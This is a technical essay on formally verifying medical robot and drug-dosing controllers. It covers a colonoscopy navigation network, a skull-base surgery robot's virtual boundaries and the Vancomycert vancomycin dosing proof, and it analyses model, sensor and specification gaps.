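They compared two training methods. Standard training rewarded the network for reaching the end of the colon and slightly penalized it for touching the wall. Constrained training also counted the time steps in which the capsule touched the wall and tried to keep the expected total below 500 per run. This limit still allows a good deal of contact, although one long touch can use up many time steps. The researchers trained 5,000 networks from different random starting points on the hardest colon model. For each method, they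 kept the 300 that reached the end most reliably with the fewest collisions.

Both methods succeeded in every colon model, with a 100% success rate. The verifier's results were very different:

| Property | Standard training: networks that break it | Constrained training: networks that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper wall bright, do not go up | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Lower wall bright, do not go down | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
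| Left wall bright, do not go left | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Right wall bright, do not go right | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |
| **Networks that satisfy all four** | **0** | **3** |

A controller can succeed in every run and still fail a property, because the verifier checks whether any input in a region produces a forbidden command, including inputs that never arose during the runs. A run also counts as a success if the capsule steers into the wall, slides along it and still reaches the end.

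Constrained training reduced the number of violations on all four properties, though only slightly on the right-hand side. If passing one property had no bearing on passing the others, about ten of the 300 constrained networks would have passed all four. Only three did, which suggests that networks that are better at avoiding one wall tend to be worse at avoiding another. Safety did not require a longer route. The published path lengths for constrained training come from one of the three successful networks, which took the shortest path of the methods compared on three of the four colon models.

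Verification is an effective filter here because a proof holds no matter how many candidate networks the developer tried first. A good test score is weaker evidence when the developer has tried many, since a mediocre network may score well by luck.

### What "completely safe" covers

Corsi and colleagues call the three remaining networks "completely safe", in the sense that each network avoids one particular command in each of four regions of brightness values. The properties are open-loop and allow any of the other four commands.

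One of those commands is "center", which drives the tip straight ahead. If the tip is 5 mm below the upper wall and points 20 degrees upwards, "center" moves it towards the wall at 3 mm/s × sin 20°, or about 1 mm/s. The tip touches the wall after about five seconds, although the network satisfies all four properties throughout.

Turning would not keep the tip from hitting a rigid wall 5 mm away. At the published speeds of 3 mm/s forward and 0.017 radians per second in turning, the tip follows a circle with a radius of 176 mm. Starting at 20 degrees, it would rise another 176 × (1 − cos 20°) = 10.6 mm before levelling out. A real colon wall stretches and can guide the tip round, which may be why the simulated capsule got through every bend. But no proof about this network's choice among its five commands could rule out wall contact, because the endoscope has no command to stop or reverse.

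This matters most when the wall is straight ahead. The whole image is then bright, and none of the four properties applies, because each requires twelve dark squares. They also do not apply when the top row and the left column are both bright, as they might be in a corner, or when one square in the top row has a brightness of 0.7. A fifth property could forbid "center" for an entirely bright image, but every other command would also push the tip forward.

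The properties also rely on brightness as a substitute for distance. They show that a network steers away from nearby walls only if the image falls into one of the four regions whenever the tip is within some stated distance of a wall. Corsi and colleagues did not test this assumption under different lighting, and they left fluids, polyps and movements of the colon to future work. Dark fluid on a nearby wall could lower its brightness below 0.8, and the property would then no longer apply. A reflection from a distant fold could make the property apply when it should not, and stop the endoscope from turning the right way. The natural way to test the assumption would be to measure brightness against true distance in real colons.

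### Could a real colon produce the counterexamples?

One counterexample from the colonoscopy study seems to show how fragile a network can be. A network from standard training commands a safe move on one grid but steers towards the bright wall on another that differs by 0.18 in a single square.

But the verifier can vary each square's brightness independently within its range, so the twelve darker squares can take any combination of values from 0 to 0.6. In a colon, a single lamp lights a continuous surface, so neighbouring squares usually have similar values. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be patterns, such as a chequerboard, that would not occur in a colon.

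Corsi and colleagues marked where one network from standard training broke the properties in a simulated colon, and many of these places were at sharp bends. The simulator produced the images that caused these violations. However, all 300 networks from standard training broke the property for the upper wall, and the researchers suggest that the images involved may have been rare in training. If they are equally rare in use, these violations would seldom matter. The published results do not separate counterexamples that arise in the simulator from those that depend on rare images.

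*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers networks that carry a memory from one step to the next, where a related problem arises. The memory is an input, so a verifier that sampled its values uniformly could count violations at memory states the network never reaches. This might be solved by filtering out impossible inputs before counting. For endoscope images, the filter would need a reliable description of which brightness grids are possible, and if it wrongly removed a real image, the proof would be unsound for the patient in whom that image appeared.

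Without a filter, an impossible counterexample can lead a developer to reject a good network, but it cannot make a bad one pass. Some of the 297 rejected constrained networks may therefore be safe on every image that a colon could produce in these four regions. The proofs for the three that passed cover every image in the regions, possible or impossible, but not the real images outside them.

### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

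Researchers have published little direct follow-up in medicine. *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari's doctoral thesis signed in February 2026, returns to the colonoscopy work as its main medical application. It describes current verification techniques as hard to scale and hand-written properties as brittle. One proposed remedy is to collect properties automatically. When a robot reaches an unsafe state, the method draws a small box of inputs around that state, stores the box as a property, and merges it with similar boxes. These properties start from situations that have occurred, which should make their counterexamples more realistic, but they can miss dangers that the robot did not meet in training.

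Related methods have advanced mainly outside surgery. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) maps the inputs on which a network makes unsafe choices and uses the map to design a safety filter. In one example, a robot boat must not turn towards a nearby coastline. The mapping is probabilistic and is meant to err towards labelling safe inputs as unsafe. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a trained robot's commands when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. It uses lightweight networks to make this feasible.

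Literature reviews also suggest that verification of surgical controllers is still rare. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a 2026 review, sorts 46 articles into 18 application areas, none surgical or medical, but most of the areas are types of network, so a medical example could be filed under one of them. *Emerging Endorobotic and AI Technologies in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, also from 2026, reports that colonoscopy controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including the verified ones, have not moved beyond simulators, laboratory models and small user studies.

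Surgical policies have moved away from the form that made these two studies possible. Shahid and colleagues found that most surgical reinforcement learning now uses continuous commands, such as a velocity, instead of a short list of moves. A verifier can bound a velocity, but a property such as "do not command left" has to become a numerical limit on leftward speed. The larger obstacle is again the input, because image-based policies receive whole endoscope frames. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) left the network unverified and used a safety filter to correct its commands.

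Some recent endoscope controllers have the command that the colonoscopy network lacked. The system in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026) navigates the airways of the lung with separate commands for moving forward, moving backward and bending. *BiliVLA* (2026) steers an endoscope towards the bile ducts, and its training data pair every image of contact with the wall with the command "backward". With such commands, a developer could write the missing property, that the network never commands "forward" when the wall is directly ahead. Proving it would still require a small enough network and a precise description of what a wall directly ahead looks like.

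## Can a proof cover the robot and the patient over time?

The colonoscopy networks that passed all four properties could still drive the endoscope into the wall, because each property covered only one command and the tip kept moving afterwards. To rule out contact, a proof has to cover the loop of sensor, network, motor and tissue for the whole procedure. Researchers either compute every state the system might reach, step by step, or find an invariant and prove that no step breaks it. The most complete medical proofs so far use invariants, and they cover a surgical robot with a hand-written controller and a neural network that chooses antibiotic doses.

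### Why one safe command is not enough

Suppose an instrument is 10 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 50 mm/s. The arm can slow it by at most 100 mm/s every second, so it needs 50²/(2 × 100) = 12.5 mm to stop. The instrument has not touched the artery yet, but no available command, including full braking, can now prevent a collision. The controller should have started braking fully by the time the instrument was 12.5 mm away.

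Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* with the example of a car going too fast to stop. They call the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable the "losing set". A check that blocks only commands whose next state is unsafe would act too late, so a closed-loop proof must also keep the system out of the losing set.

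### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis begins with a set of possible starting states, usually a box. The verifier bounds the network's commands over that box, then uses the equations of motion to compute a new box that contains every state the system could be in at the next command. It repeats this for each step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how the software behind the competition-winning verifier can bound the network and the equations of motion together as one calculation. Kresse and colleagues also bound the states between commands, since an instrument could cross a limit and return before the next reading. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps covered.

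The boxes must contain every state the system can reach, or the proof could miss a dangerous one. Any extra space in them can grow with every step. Suppose an instrument is at most 1 mm off target in either direction, and a network corrects half of the offset at each step, so the true offset halves every time. If the verifier stores only two ranges, −1 to 1 mm for the offset and −0.5 to 0.5 mm for the correction, it loses the link between them. It must then allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so the next range is −1.5 to 1.5 mm. After ten steps the range is about ±58 mm, although the true offset is at most a thousandth of a millimetre.

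A better verifier tracks how the correction depends on the offset. If it can prove that the correction is always within 0.1 mm of half the offset, the range shrinks to ±0.6 mm after one step, then to ±0.4 mm, and eventually settles near ±0.2 mm. The verifier can stop after the first step, because every state that starts within ±1 mm is back within ±1 mm one step later, and the same argument applies to all later steps. Kresse and colleagues use this test to certify safety for unlimited time, ending the computation when the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones.

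With realistic networks and motion, the boxes often grow too fast for this to happen. Time-limited guarantees typically cover seconds, not minutes or hours, according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). A robot that issues five commands per second, like the one in the rabbit operations, takes 18,000 steps in an hour. A failed analysis does not show that the robot is dangerous, because the unsafe states may lie in the excess part of a box. No algorithm can determine exactly whether any given system that combines software with continuous motion can reach an unsafe state.

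Kresse and colleagues use failed analyses to repair controllers. When a box reaches an unsafe state, their program searches backwards through earlier steps for a command it can replace and changes the controller only there. The method works on controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells, with one fixed command per cell. They repaired controllers for car-following, docking and driving tasks, but none for medical tasks.

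### Invariants and differential dynamic logic

An invariant replaces the long chain of boxes with a single condition. For the braking instrument, a suitable condition is that the remaining distance d is at least the braking distance, v²/(2b), where v is the speed towards the artery and b is the strongest braking. The proof needs three facts:

- The condition holds at the start.
- Whenever it holds, the instrument has not passed the artery's surface.
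- If it holds at the beginning of a control cycle, it holds throughout that cycle.

Together they cover ten cycles or ten million. Errors do not accumulate, because every cycle starts from the same condition.

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for writing and proving such claims. Its models are short programs in which ordinary instructions alternate with differential equations, which describe how positions and speeds change while time passes. Adapted from the car model of Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, the claim about the instrument looks like this:

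d ≥ v²/(2b) → [ (brake, or accelerate if the test passes; then move for up to T seconds)* ] d ≥ 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the instrument starts with enough room to brake, it never passes the artery's surface, however many cycles follow. The test permits acceleration only if there would still be room to brake at the end of the cycle. For example, suppose T is 0.1 seconds and the arm can accelerate or brake at 100 mm/s². An instrument moving at 20 mm/s would travel 2.5 mm while speeding up to 30 mm/s and then need 4.5 mm to stop, so the test permits acceleration only if the instrument is at least 7 mm from the artery's surface.

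The rules of the logic split a claim into smaller ones. The rule for loops replaces the star with the three facts above, and other rules deal with the differential equations, leaving arithmetic that a computer can check. The proof can leave b and T as symbols, so it covers arms with different brakes and cycle times. As Fulton and Platzer note, no algorithm can find such proofs in every case. Traditionally, an expert supplied the invariant and guided the difficult steps in a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

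### The skull-base surgery robot

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built an experimental robot for operations at the base of the skull, where major arteries and nerves lie close together. The surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument. The robot measures the force of the surgeon's hand and converts it into a velocity for the instrument. Its control program was written by hand, so there was no neural network to verify.

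Before the operation, the surgeon marks the permitted region with flat virtual boundaries. Far from a boundary the instrument moves freely. Within a distance D of it lies a slow zone, where the program removes part of the movement towards the boundary:

new velocity = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity the surgeon's force would produce, d is the distance to the boundary, and n is an arrow of length 1 that points from the boundary into the permitted region. The product v · n is the speed away from the boundary, so it is negative when the instrument approaches. Halfway through the slow zone the program removes half of the approach speed, and at the boundary it removes all of it. The program does not restrict movement along the boundary.

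Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, tried to prove that an instrument that starts in the permitted region never leaves it. Their proof succeeded for a single boundary when they assumed that the robot reacts instantly. But the real robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. When they added this delay to the model, they found that a fast instrument could cross the whole slow zone before the robot reacted. At 100 mm/s, it travels 1.8 mm in that time. They then redesigned the program to predict the instrument's path over the next cycle and intervene in advance, which made it provably safe for one boundary. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) presents a simplified single-boundary proof of this kind.

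The proof failed when there were several boundaries, and the failed step led to a counterexample. The program corrected the velocity for one boundary at a time, starting each correction from the result of the previous one. When two boundaries meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the instrument through the other.

This example applies the robot's actual rule to invented numbers. Two boundaries, A and B, meet at 60 degrees, and the surgeon pushes the instrument into the corner at 10 mm/s. At the boundaries, the program should remove all movement towards either one.

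| Stage | Speed towards A | Speed towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's push | 5 mm/s | 5 mm/s |
| After the correction for A | 0 | 7.5 mm/s |
| After the correction for B | 3.75 mm/s | 0 |

The correction for A pushes the instrument towards B, and the correction for B then pushes it back towards A. The instrument leaves the permitted region at 3.75 mm/s, although the program has applied both corrections as written. If A and B met at a right angle, neither correction would affect the other, and at a wider angle each would help the other.

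Kouskoulas and colleagues repaired the program by multiplying the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting part of it. Multiplication can slow a movement but cannot change its direction, so a later boundary cannot undo an earlier correction. If the instrument is 0.5 mm from a boundary and would travel 1 mm towards it in the next cycle, the factor is one half. In the corner example, the instrument stops. The drawback is that the boundary feels sticky to the surgeon, because the factor also slows movement along it. Movement away from the boundary stays free.

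They then proved the new program safe for any number of flat boundaries at any angles in three dimensions. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps. People wrote the script that guides the proof, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

Accounts of this work present the fault as one that testing had missed. KIT's *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics* mentions two errors that had escaped state-of-the-art engineering, testing and validation. In Carnegie Mellon University (2013), Kouskoulas says the team had tested the robot and its algorithm extensively, including on cadavers. According to the technical paper, however, the cadaver experiment used an earlier rule, which slowed movement in every direction near a boundary. The designers introduced the subtracting rule afterwards because surgeons could not easily move away from a boundary under the old one, so that experiment could not have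 revealed the corner fault. They had also noticed that the new calculation was irregular at acute angles, but did not know whether this mattered in practice. The proof attempt revealed how this irregularity could let the instrument escape, and the repaired program came with a guarantee that covered corners nobody had tried.

### Checking a network against a proved rule

A neural network is much harder to verify in differential dynamic logic than a hand-written program, because the proof would have to include the arithmetic on its thousands of weights. Teuber and colleagues avoid this with VerSAILLE, which divides the work between a theorem prover and a neural network verifier.

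The theorem prover works on a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state without choosing among them. The braking rule above is an envelope because it always allows braking and allows acceleration when the test passes. Once the envelope is proved safe, the existing tool ModelPlex converts it into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted commands. The verifier then performs an open-loop check of whether the network's command satisfies the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a sound verifier finds no counterexample, a theorem guarantees that the network and the modelled system together are safe for unlimited time.

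Open-loop properties like those in the colonoscopy study were hand-written descriptions of sensible behaviour. In VerSAILLE, the property comes from a proof about the motion, so a controller that satisfies it keeps the modelled system safe.

The formulas usually contain products and squares, such as v², while most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, that splits each question into linear pieces and rechecks any apparent counterexample exactly. Their main test was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They considered intruders in level flight and analysed eight cases separately, according to the advice the pilot had already received. The networks were safe in two cases, each proved in about 20 minutes, and unsafe in six. In one counterexample, a network reversed its earlier advice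 to climb, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The analysis left out the message "clear of conflict".

They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units, far fewer than any camera-based surgical policy has. None of their examples is medical, and every new application needs an envelope that someone has proved safe.

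### A network that chooses antibiotic doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete proof for a learned medical controller. Its controller only sets the size of the next drug dose, unlike a surgical robot, which moves instruments. It still forms a closed loop with the patient, because each dose changes the drug concentration on which the next decision depends.

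The drug is vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it outputs a dose every 12 hours. Its two hidden layers have 128 and 64 ReLU units. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated records of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a fixed rule that imitated a clinician chose the doses.

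The patient model treats the body as one well-mixed container. A swallowed dose D passes into the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant ka, and the body removes it at a rate set by an elimination constant ke. With a volume of distribution Vd (the size of the container), the dose adds this much to the concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D · ka / (Vd · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

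The concentration rises while absorption is faster than elimination, peaks at t* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke), and then falls. Because elimination in the model is proportional to concentration, the contributions of separate doses add up.

The invariant is that the total concentration never exceeds a safe limit. To preserve it, the network has to satisfy one condition every time it chooses a dose:

present concentration + peak rise from the next dose ≤ safe limit

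The proof also requires doses to be at least t* apart. Every earlier dose is then past its peak when a new one is given, so the drug left from earlier doses can only decline. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. By induction on the number of doses, the theorem holds for a treatment of any length.

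#### A worked example

The values below are illustrative, not clinical. Let ka be 1 per hour, ke 0.1 per hour, Vd 50 litres and the safe limit 20 mg/L. The concentration peaks after ln(10)/0.9 = 2.6 hours, and each 1,000 mg raises it by at most 15.5 mg/L, so a patient with no drug in the blood can safely receive 1,000 mg. Twelve hours later, when the next dose is due, 6.7 mg/L remains.

| Second dose | Present concentration | Peak rise from this dose | Sum used by the condition | Actual peak in the model |
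|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | 6.7 mg/L | 15.5 mg/L | 22.2 mg/L | 20.7 mg/L |
| 850 mg | 6.7 mg/L | 13.2 mg/L | 19.9 mg/L | 18.4 mg/L |

The condition correctly forbids a second dose of 1,000 mg, which would push the concentration past the limit. Checking each dose separately would have missed this, since either dose alone raises the concentration by only 15.5 mg/L. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary because it adds the full present concentration to the new peak, although part of the old drug disappears during the 2.6 hours before that peak. It therefore forbids some doses that would be harmless in the model.

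#### Dividing the proof

The theorem prover Rocq handles the drug equations and the induction over doses, which involve exponentials and unlimited time. The neural network verifier Marabou checks that the network satisfies the dose condition. This division works because the peak rise is proportional to the dose, so once ka, ke and Vd have numerical values, the condition is linear in the network's input and output, as Marabou requires. A third program, Vehicle, translates one specification for both tools, which reduces the risk that they prove slightly different properties.

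Marabou covers every combination of inputs within these ranges: ages 18 to 89, weights of 50 to 100 kg, temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and concentrations from zero to the limit. The Rocq proof treats ka, ke and Vd as variables, but Marabou needs numbers for them, so a patient with different constants needs a new Marabou run but not a new Rocq proof.

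At the concentration limit, the only permitted dose is zero. Marabou could not handle the condition written with "at most", and no dose at the limit satisfies it when written with "less than". Sirman and colleagues therefore proved the "less than" version for concentrations up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they required the network's output to be below a tiny threshold and treated any such dose as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two conditions together are sufficient.

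The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the final theorem. The published theorem also has a gap for patients who already have the drug in their blood at the start. This drug affects the network's choice of first dose, but the theorem's total includes only the doses the controller gave. The same argument should extend to these patients if the earlier drug is past its peak.

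The theorem rules out only overdoses, and only in the model. A network that always gave negligible doses would satisfy the theorem but leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network only to demonstrate the method, so they did not evaluate how well it treats patients. Whether the one-container model suits vancomycin in a hospital is a separate clinical question.

### AI-written proofs

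Sirman and colleagues say the time needed to find and prove such properties is an obstacle to industrial use. Language models reduced part of this work in 2026. Using language models for this is safe because theorem provers reject faulty proofs, whatever their source.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X, the current theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. The model proposed a proof, KeYmaera X reported where it failed, and the model summarised the result and tried again. The researchers chose five problems that existing automatic methods could not solve, including train brakes, a chemical reaction and a nuclear plant's cooling system. The model proved all five, on a budget of 24 dollars each. According to the researchers' informal account, the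 cooling problem had taken a human expert three days. The first successful set of runs took 47 minutes and cost about 7 dollars.

In a harder task, the model also had to find the control envelope and the starting conditions under which the envelope is safe. It succeeded on four of the five problems. VerSAILLE needs an envelope as input, so a developer could use a language model to find and prove one, then use a verifier to check a network against it. Kabra and colleagues did not attempt the second step.

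In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose barrier certificates, which are formulas whose sign separates safe states from dangerous ones. If the formula starts at zero or above, is negative in every dangerous state, and always increases when it equals zero, the system can never reach a dangerous state. They also included stability certificates, which show that a system stays near a target state. Automatic solvers checked the conditions first, and the model wrote proofs in Lean, a theorem prover, for those the solvers could not settle. Together, these methods verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. On the 51 problems that earlier tools could accept, they verified 40, while the earlier tools verified 11 under the same strict conditions. The controllers in these problems were formulas, not neural networks.

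These results come from engineering benchmarks, and neither group verified a medical robot. They suggest that writing the proof no longer has to be most of the work for a problem as small as the dosing controller. Describing the system correctly still takes expert work. The skull-base proof became informative only after the researchers added the robot's delay and more than one boundary to the model. If a language model had proved the first version, in which the robot reacted instantly and there was only one boundary, the proof would have been valid but the corner fault would have remained.

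Doll and Shames (2026) explain in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* that Lean's small checking program removes the need to trust a numerical solver or a long hand-written argument, and that it can repeat the check whenever the system changes. But it doesn't check whether the definitions in a theorem describe the intended system, and a slightly wrong definition can make a false claim provable.

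## What does a proof take for granted?

A valid proof can still fail to protect a patient in four ways. The patient's body may behave differently from the model (model error), and sensor readings may differ from the true state (a perception gap). The property being proved may leave out a harm that matters (a specification gap), or the running program may differ from the network that the verifier analysed (an implementation gap). Vancomycert, the antibiotic dosing controller of Sirman and colleagues, is a good test case because clinical data exist for many of its assumptions.

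### The patient model

A proof about soft tissue needs only a limit that the tissue's movement never exceeds, not a prediction of how the tissue will move. In the suction example, this is the 5 mm/s limit on the bowel wall. Specialists call such a limit a sound over-approximation. It must cover every movement that happens, but it may also cover some that never do.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay in defence of formal guarantees, describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The engineers used three extra springs to model the hardest part, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But no one had proved a limit on the springs' error, so the model could not have supported a safety proof.

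A realistic limit on how far tissue can move may be too wide for the robot to do its job. Suppose a cough can push the bowel wall 8 mm towards the suction tip faster than the arm can retreat. For a proof to cover coughing, the controller must keep the tip more than 8 mm from the wall at all times, so it cannot remove fluid lying against the wall. The developer could instead exclude coughing and rely on the anaesthetist to prevent it, but then the safety claim also depends on the anaesthetic. Bleeding and cutting are harder to bound, because they change what tissue is present and where its edges are.

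Drug concentrations should be easier to model, since hospitals measure them routinely. Yet Vancomycert's patient model is for a swallowed drug, while clinicians treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* describes the drug as poorly absorbed by mouth. According to *Vancomycin Capsules Prescribing Information*, the capsules work only for two gut infections.

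The difference affects the shape of the curve as well as the route. Pfizer reports that in people with normal kidneys, repeated one-gram infusions lasting an hour produce average concentrations of about 63 mg/L at the end of the infusion, 23 mg/L two hours after it and 8 mg/L eleven hours after it. The concentration falls by about 40% an hour over the first two hours and by about 11% an hour after that. A model that treats the body as a single well-mixed container predicts the same percentage fall every hour, so no choice of constants fits all three readings. Fitted to the two later readings, it would put the concentration at the end of the infusion at 29 mg/L, less than half the measured value. A controller proved safe with that model could still give a dose that takes the patient to twice the limit.

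Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models with several containers exist, and they present their method as suitable for any oral drug. The method could probably be extended to infusions too. The induction over doses would still work if the drug entered the blood directly and then spread into further containers, as long as the flows were proportional to concentration. A developer would need a new formula for the peak and a new proof, but could use the same kind of argument.

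#### Constants that vary between patients

Vancomycert also treats the absorption constant ka, the elimination constant ke and the volume Vd as known numbers for each patient. The simulator that produced the training data adjusted the volume for age and weight, but Sirman and colleagues left this out of the verified property because it would have made the property non-linear. Real values vary a good deal. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacokinetic Models of Vancomycin in Adult Patients (2020-2024)* reports differences linked to age, weight and kidney function, and changes within the same patient over time. It also describes a strong effect of obesity, but Vancomycert's verified range stops at 100 kg.

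The table below uses the illustrative constants from the earlier dosing example (ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour, Vd = 50 litres) and changes one of them at a time. Exposure is the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours. In this model, a dose D adds D/(Vd · ke) to exposure.

| Patient | Peak rise from one 1,000 mg dose | Daily exposure from 1,000 mg every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 15.5 mg/L | 400 mg·h/L |
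| Volume 35 litres instead of 50 | 22.1 mg/L | 571 mg·h/L |
| Elimination half as fast | 17.1 mg/L | 800 mg·h/L |

If the safe limit is 20 mg/L, a proof that assumes a volume of 50 litres would permit a first dose of 1,000 mg. In a patient whose true volume is 35 litres, that dose would push the concentration over the limit. Slower elimination has little effect on the peak from one dose, and Vancomycert's network also receives the current concentration before each decision, so it can respond to leftover drug. But halving the rate of elimination still doubles the exposure from a given dose.

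One reply is to prove the property for the worst patient in a stated range. Because doses are never negative, a network that meets the dose condition for the largest peak rise per milligram also meets it for every smaller one, so one verifier run covers the whole range. The drawback is that every patient's dose is limited to suit the most sensitive patient. In the example, the largest permitted first dose falls from about 1,290 mg to about 900 mg, even for patients with the larger volume.

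#### Drug already in the blood

The theorem has a gap that could allow an overdose in patients who already have vancomycin in their blood. Suppose a patient starts with 18 mg/L from earlier treatment, already past its peak. The dose condition allows about 130 mg. Twelve hours later, 5.4 mg/L of the earlier drug remains, along with 0.9 mg/L from the controller's dose. But the theorem's formula calculates the network's next input from the controller's doses alone. With an input of 0.9 mg/L, the condition permits about 1,240 mg, and the true concentration would then peak near 24 mg/L.

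A controller that calculates the concentration from its own dose records would make this error, but one that reads a blood test would not, because the test measures all the drug present. Sirman and colleagues could fix this by adding a term for the earlier drug, c · e^(−ke·t), to the total and repeating the proof.

### The sensors

The suction proof assumed an exact distance reading. Suppose instead that the reading can be wrong by up to e millimetres. The network retreats whenever the reading is below 4 mm, so it is certain to retreat only when the true distance is below 4 − e. From there the gap can shrink by 1.5 mm before the next command, which leaves a guaranteed gap of 2.5 − e. With an error of 1 mm the guaranteed gap is 1.5 mm, and at 2.5 mm the guarantee disappears, so the sensor's error must stay below 2.5 mm.

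Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for systems whose motion is too complicated for such a short argument. The controller acts on an estimate, which equals the true state plus an error within stated bounds. Their method treats the error as an opponent that may choose the worst value at every moment. For each starting state x it computes

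V(x) = the smallest distance to failure that the worst sequence of errors can bring about within the time limit.

If V(x) is positive, no sequence of errors within the bounds can cause a failure from x. The program calculates V on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the time limit. When the controller is a neural network, a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN first bounds the commands the network could give for all the estimates consistent with each true state.

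Lin and colleagues' first example is a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They ran the vision network on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. They proved the aircraft safe for bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds that contained 99.7%, the original controller failed.

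The proof does not cover the other 0.32% of images, where the errors fell outside its bounds. If a robot read five images a second and made such errors at the same rate as in the test, it would make about one a minute. A single one might do no harm, but the proof cannot rule harm out. The 0.32% figure also applies only to images like those in the test set, and distribution shift could make large errors more common.

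The failed check was useful because the calculation returns the sequence of errors that causes the failure. One controller overcorrected for errors in its estimated sideways position until the aircraft left the runway. Another let the aircraft drift off the runway while its estimates showed it lined up with the centreline. Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation for many controller settings and found some that stayed safe at the 99.7% level.

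They also simulated a rover with 10,000 runs of random errors from each starting state. The runs missed many states that the calculation identified as unsafe, since random errors seldom line up in the most damaging order. Random testing is therefore a weak way to find the worst case, but some of these failures may also be very unlikely in practice.

The rover's position error grows while it drives in the dark and resets when it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long it could safely drive before switching them on. A similar calculation could determine how long a needle-steering robot may move between X-ray images, but the size of the grid limits the method. With 100 points along each axis, three state variables and time give 10^8 points, while six state variables and time would give 10^14.

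#### Why nobody can write a formula for the bile duct

A uniform error bound is often too crude. Mitra and colleagues describe perception contracts, which can allow larger errors in some situations than in others. Researchers studying automated landing used contracts to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the aircraft was provably safe. For an endoscope, the corresponding conditions might be lamp brightness, smoke and distance to the tissue.

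These methods work when the sensor has to estimate a quantity, but recognising an organ is a different problem. The statement "this image shows the bile duct" is about the patient's anatomy, and no list of pixel values is equivalent to it. Fat, inflammation, blood and lighting all change how the duct looks, and another tube can look much the same. Mitra and colleagues make a similar point about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by pixel colour. They suggest specifying instead that the system should correctly estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

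The surgical equivalent would be a statement such as "the estimated position of the bile duct is within 2 mm of the true position", which researchers can test against measurements. But a network that mistakes another duct for the bile duct may be wrong by centimetres, and a bound wide enough to include that mistake would rule out cutting anywhere nearby. Bounded-error verification therefore protects against imprecise measurement much better than against misidentified anatomy.

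### The written property

Vancomycert's property is that the drug's concentration never exceeds a ceiling, whereas clinicians judge vancomycin mainly by total exposure over 24 hours. The systematic review of models for adult patients gives the target as a 24-hour exposure of 400 to 700 times the lowest concentration that stops the bacterium from growing. If that concentration is 1 mg/L, the target is 400 to 700 mg·h/L.

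No single ceiling fits this target. To keep exposure below 700 by itself, a ceiling would have to be 29 mg/L (700/24), and the standard infusion would exceed it, since it briefly peaks at 63 mg/L on average. A ceiling above 63 mg/L would permit the infusion, but it would also let a patient stay at 60 mg/L all day, for an exposure of 1,440. A better specification would limit exposure directly. In the one-container model exposure is proportional to dose, so the limit could be a linear condition that existing verifiers accept, although the network would need its recent doses as inputs. The proof would then depend heavily on the elimination constant, as the 800 in the table shows.

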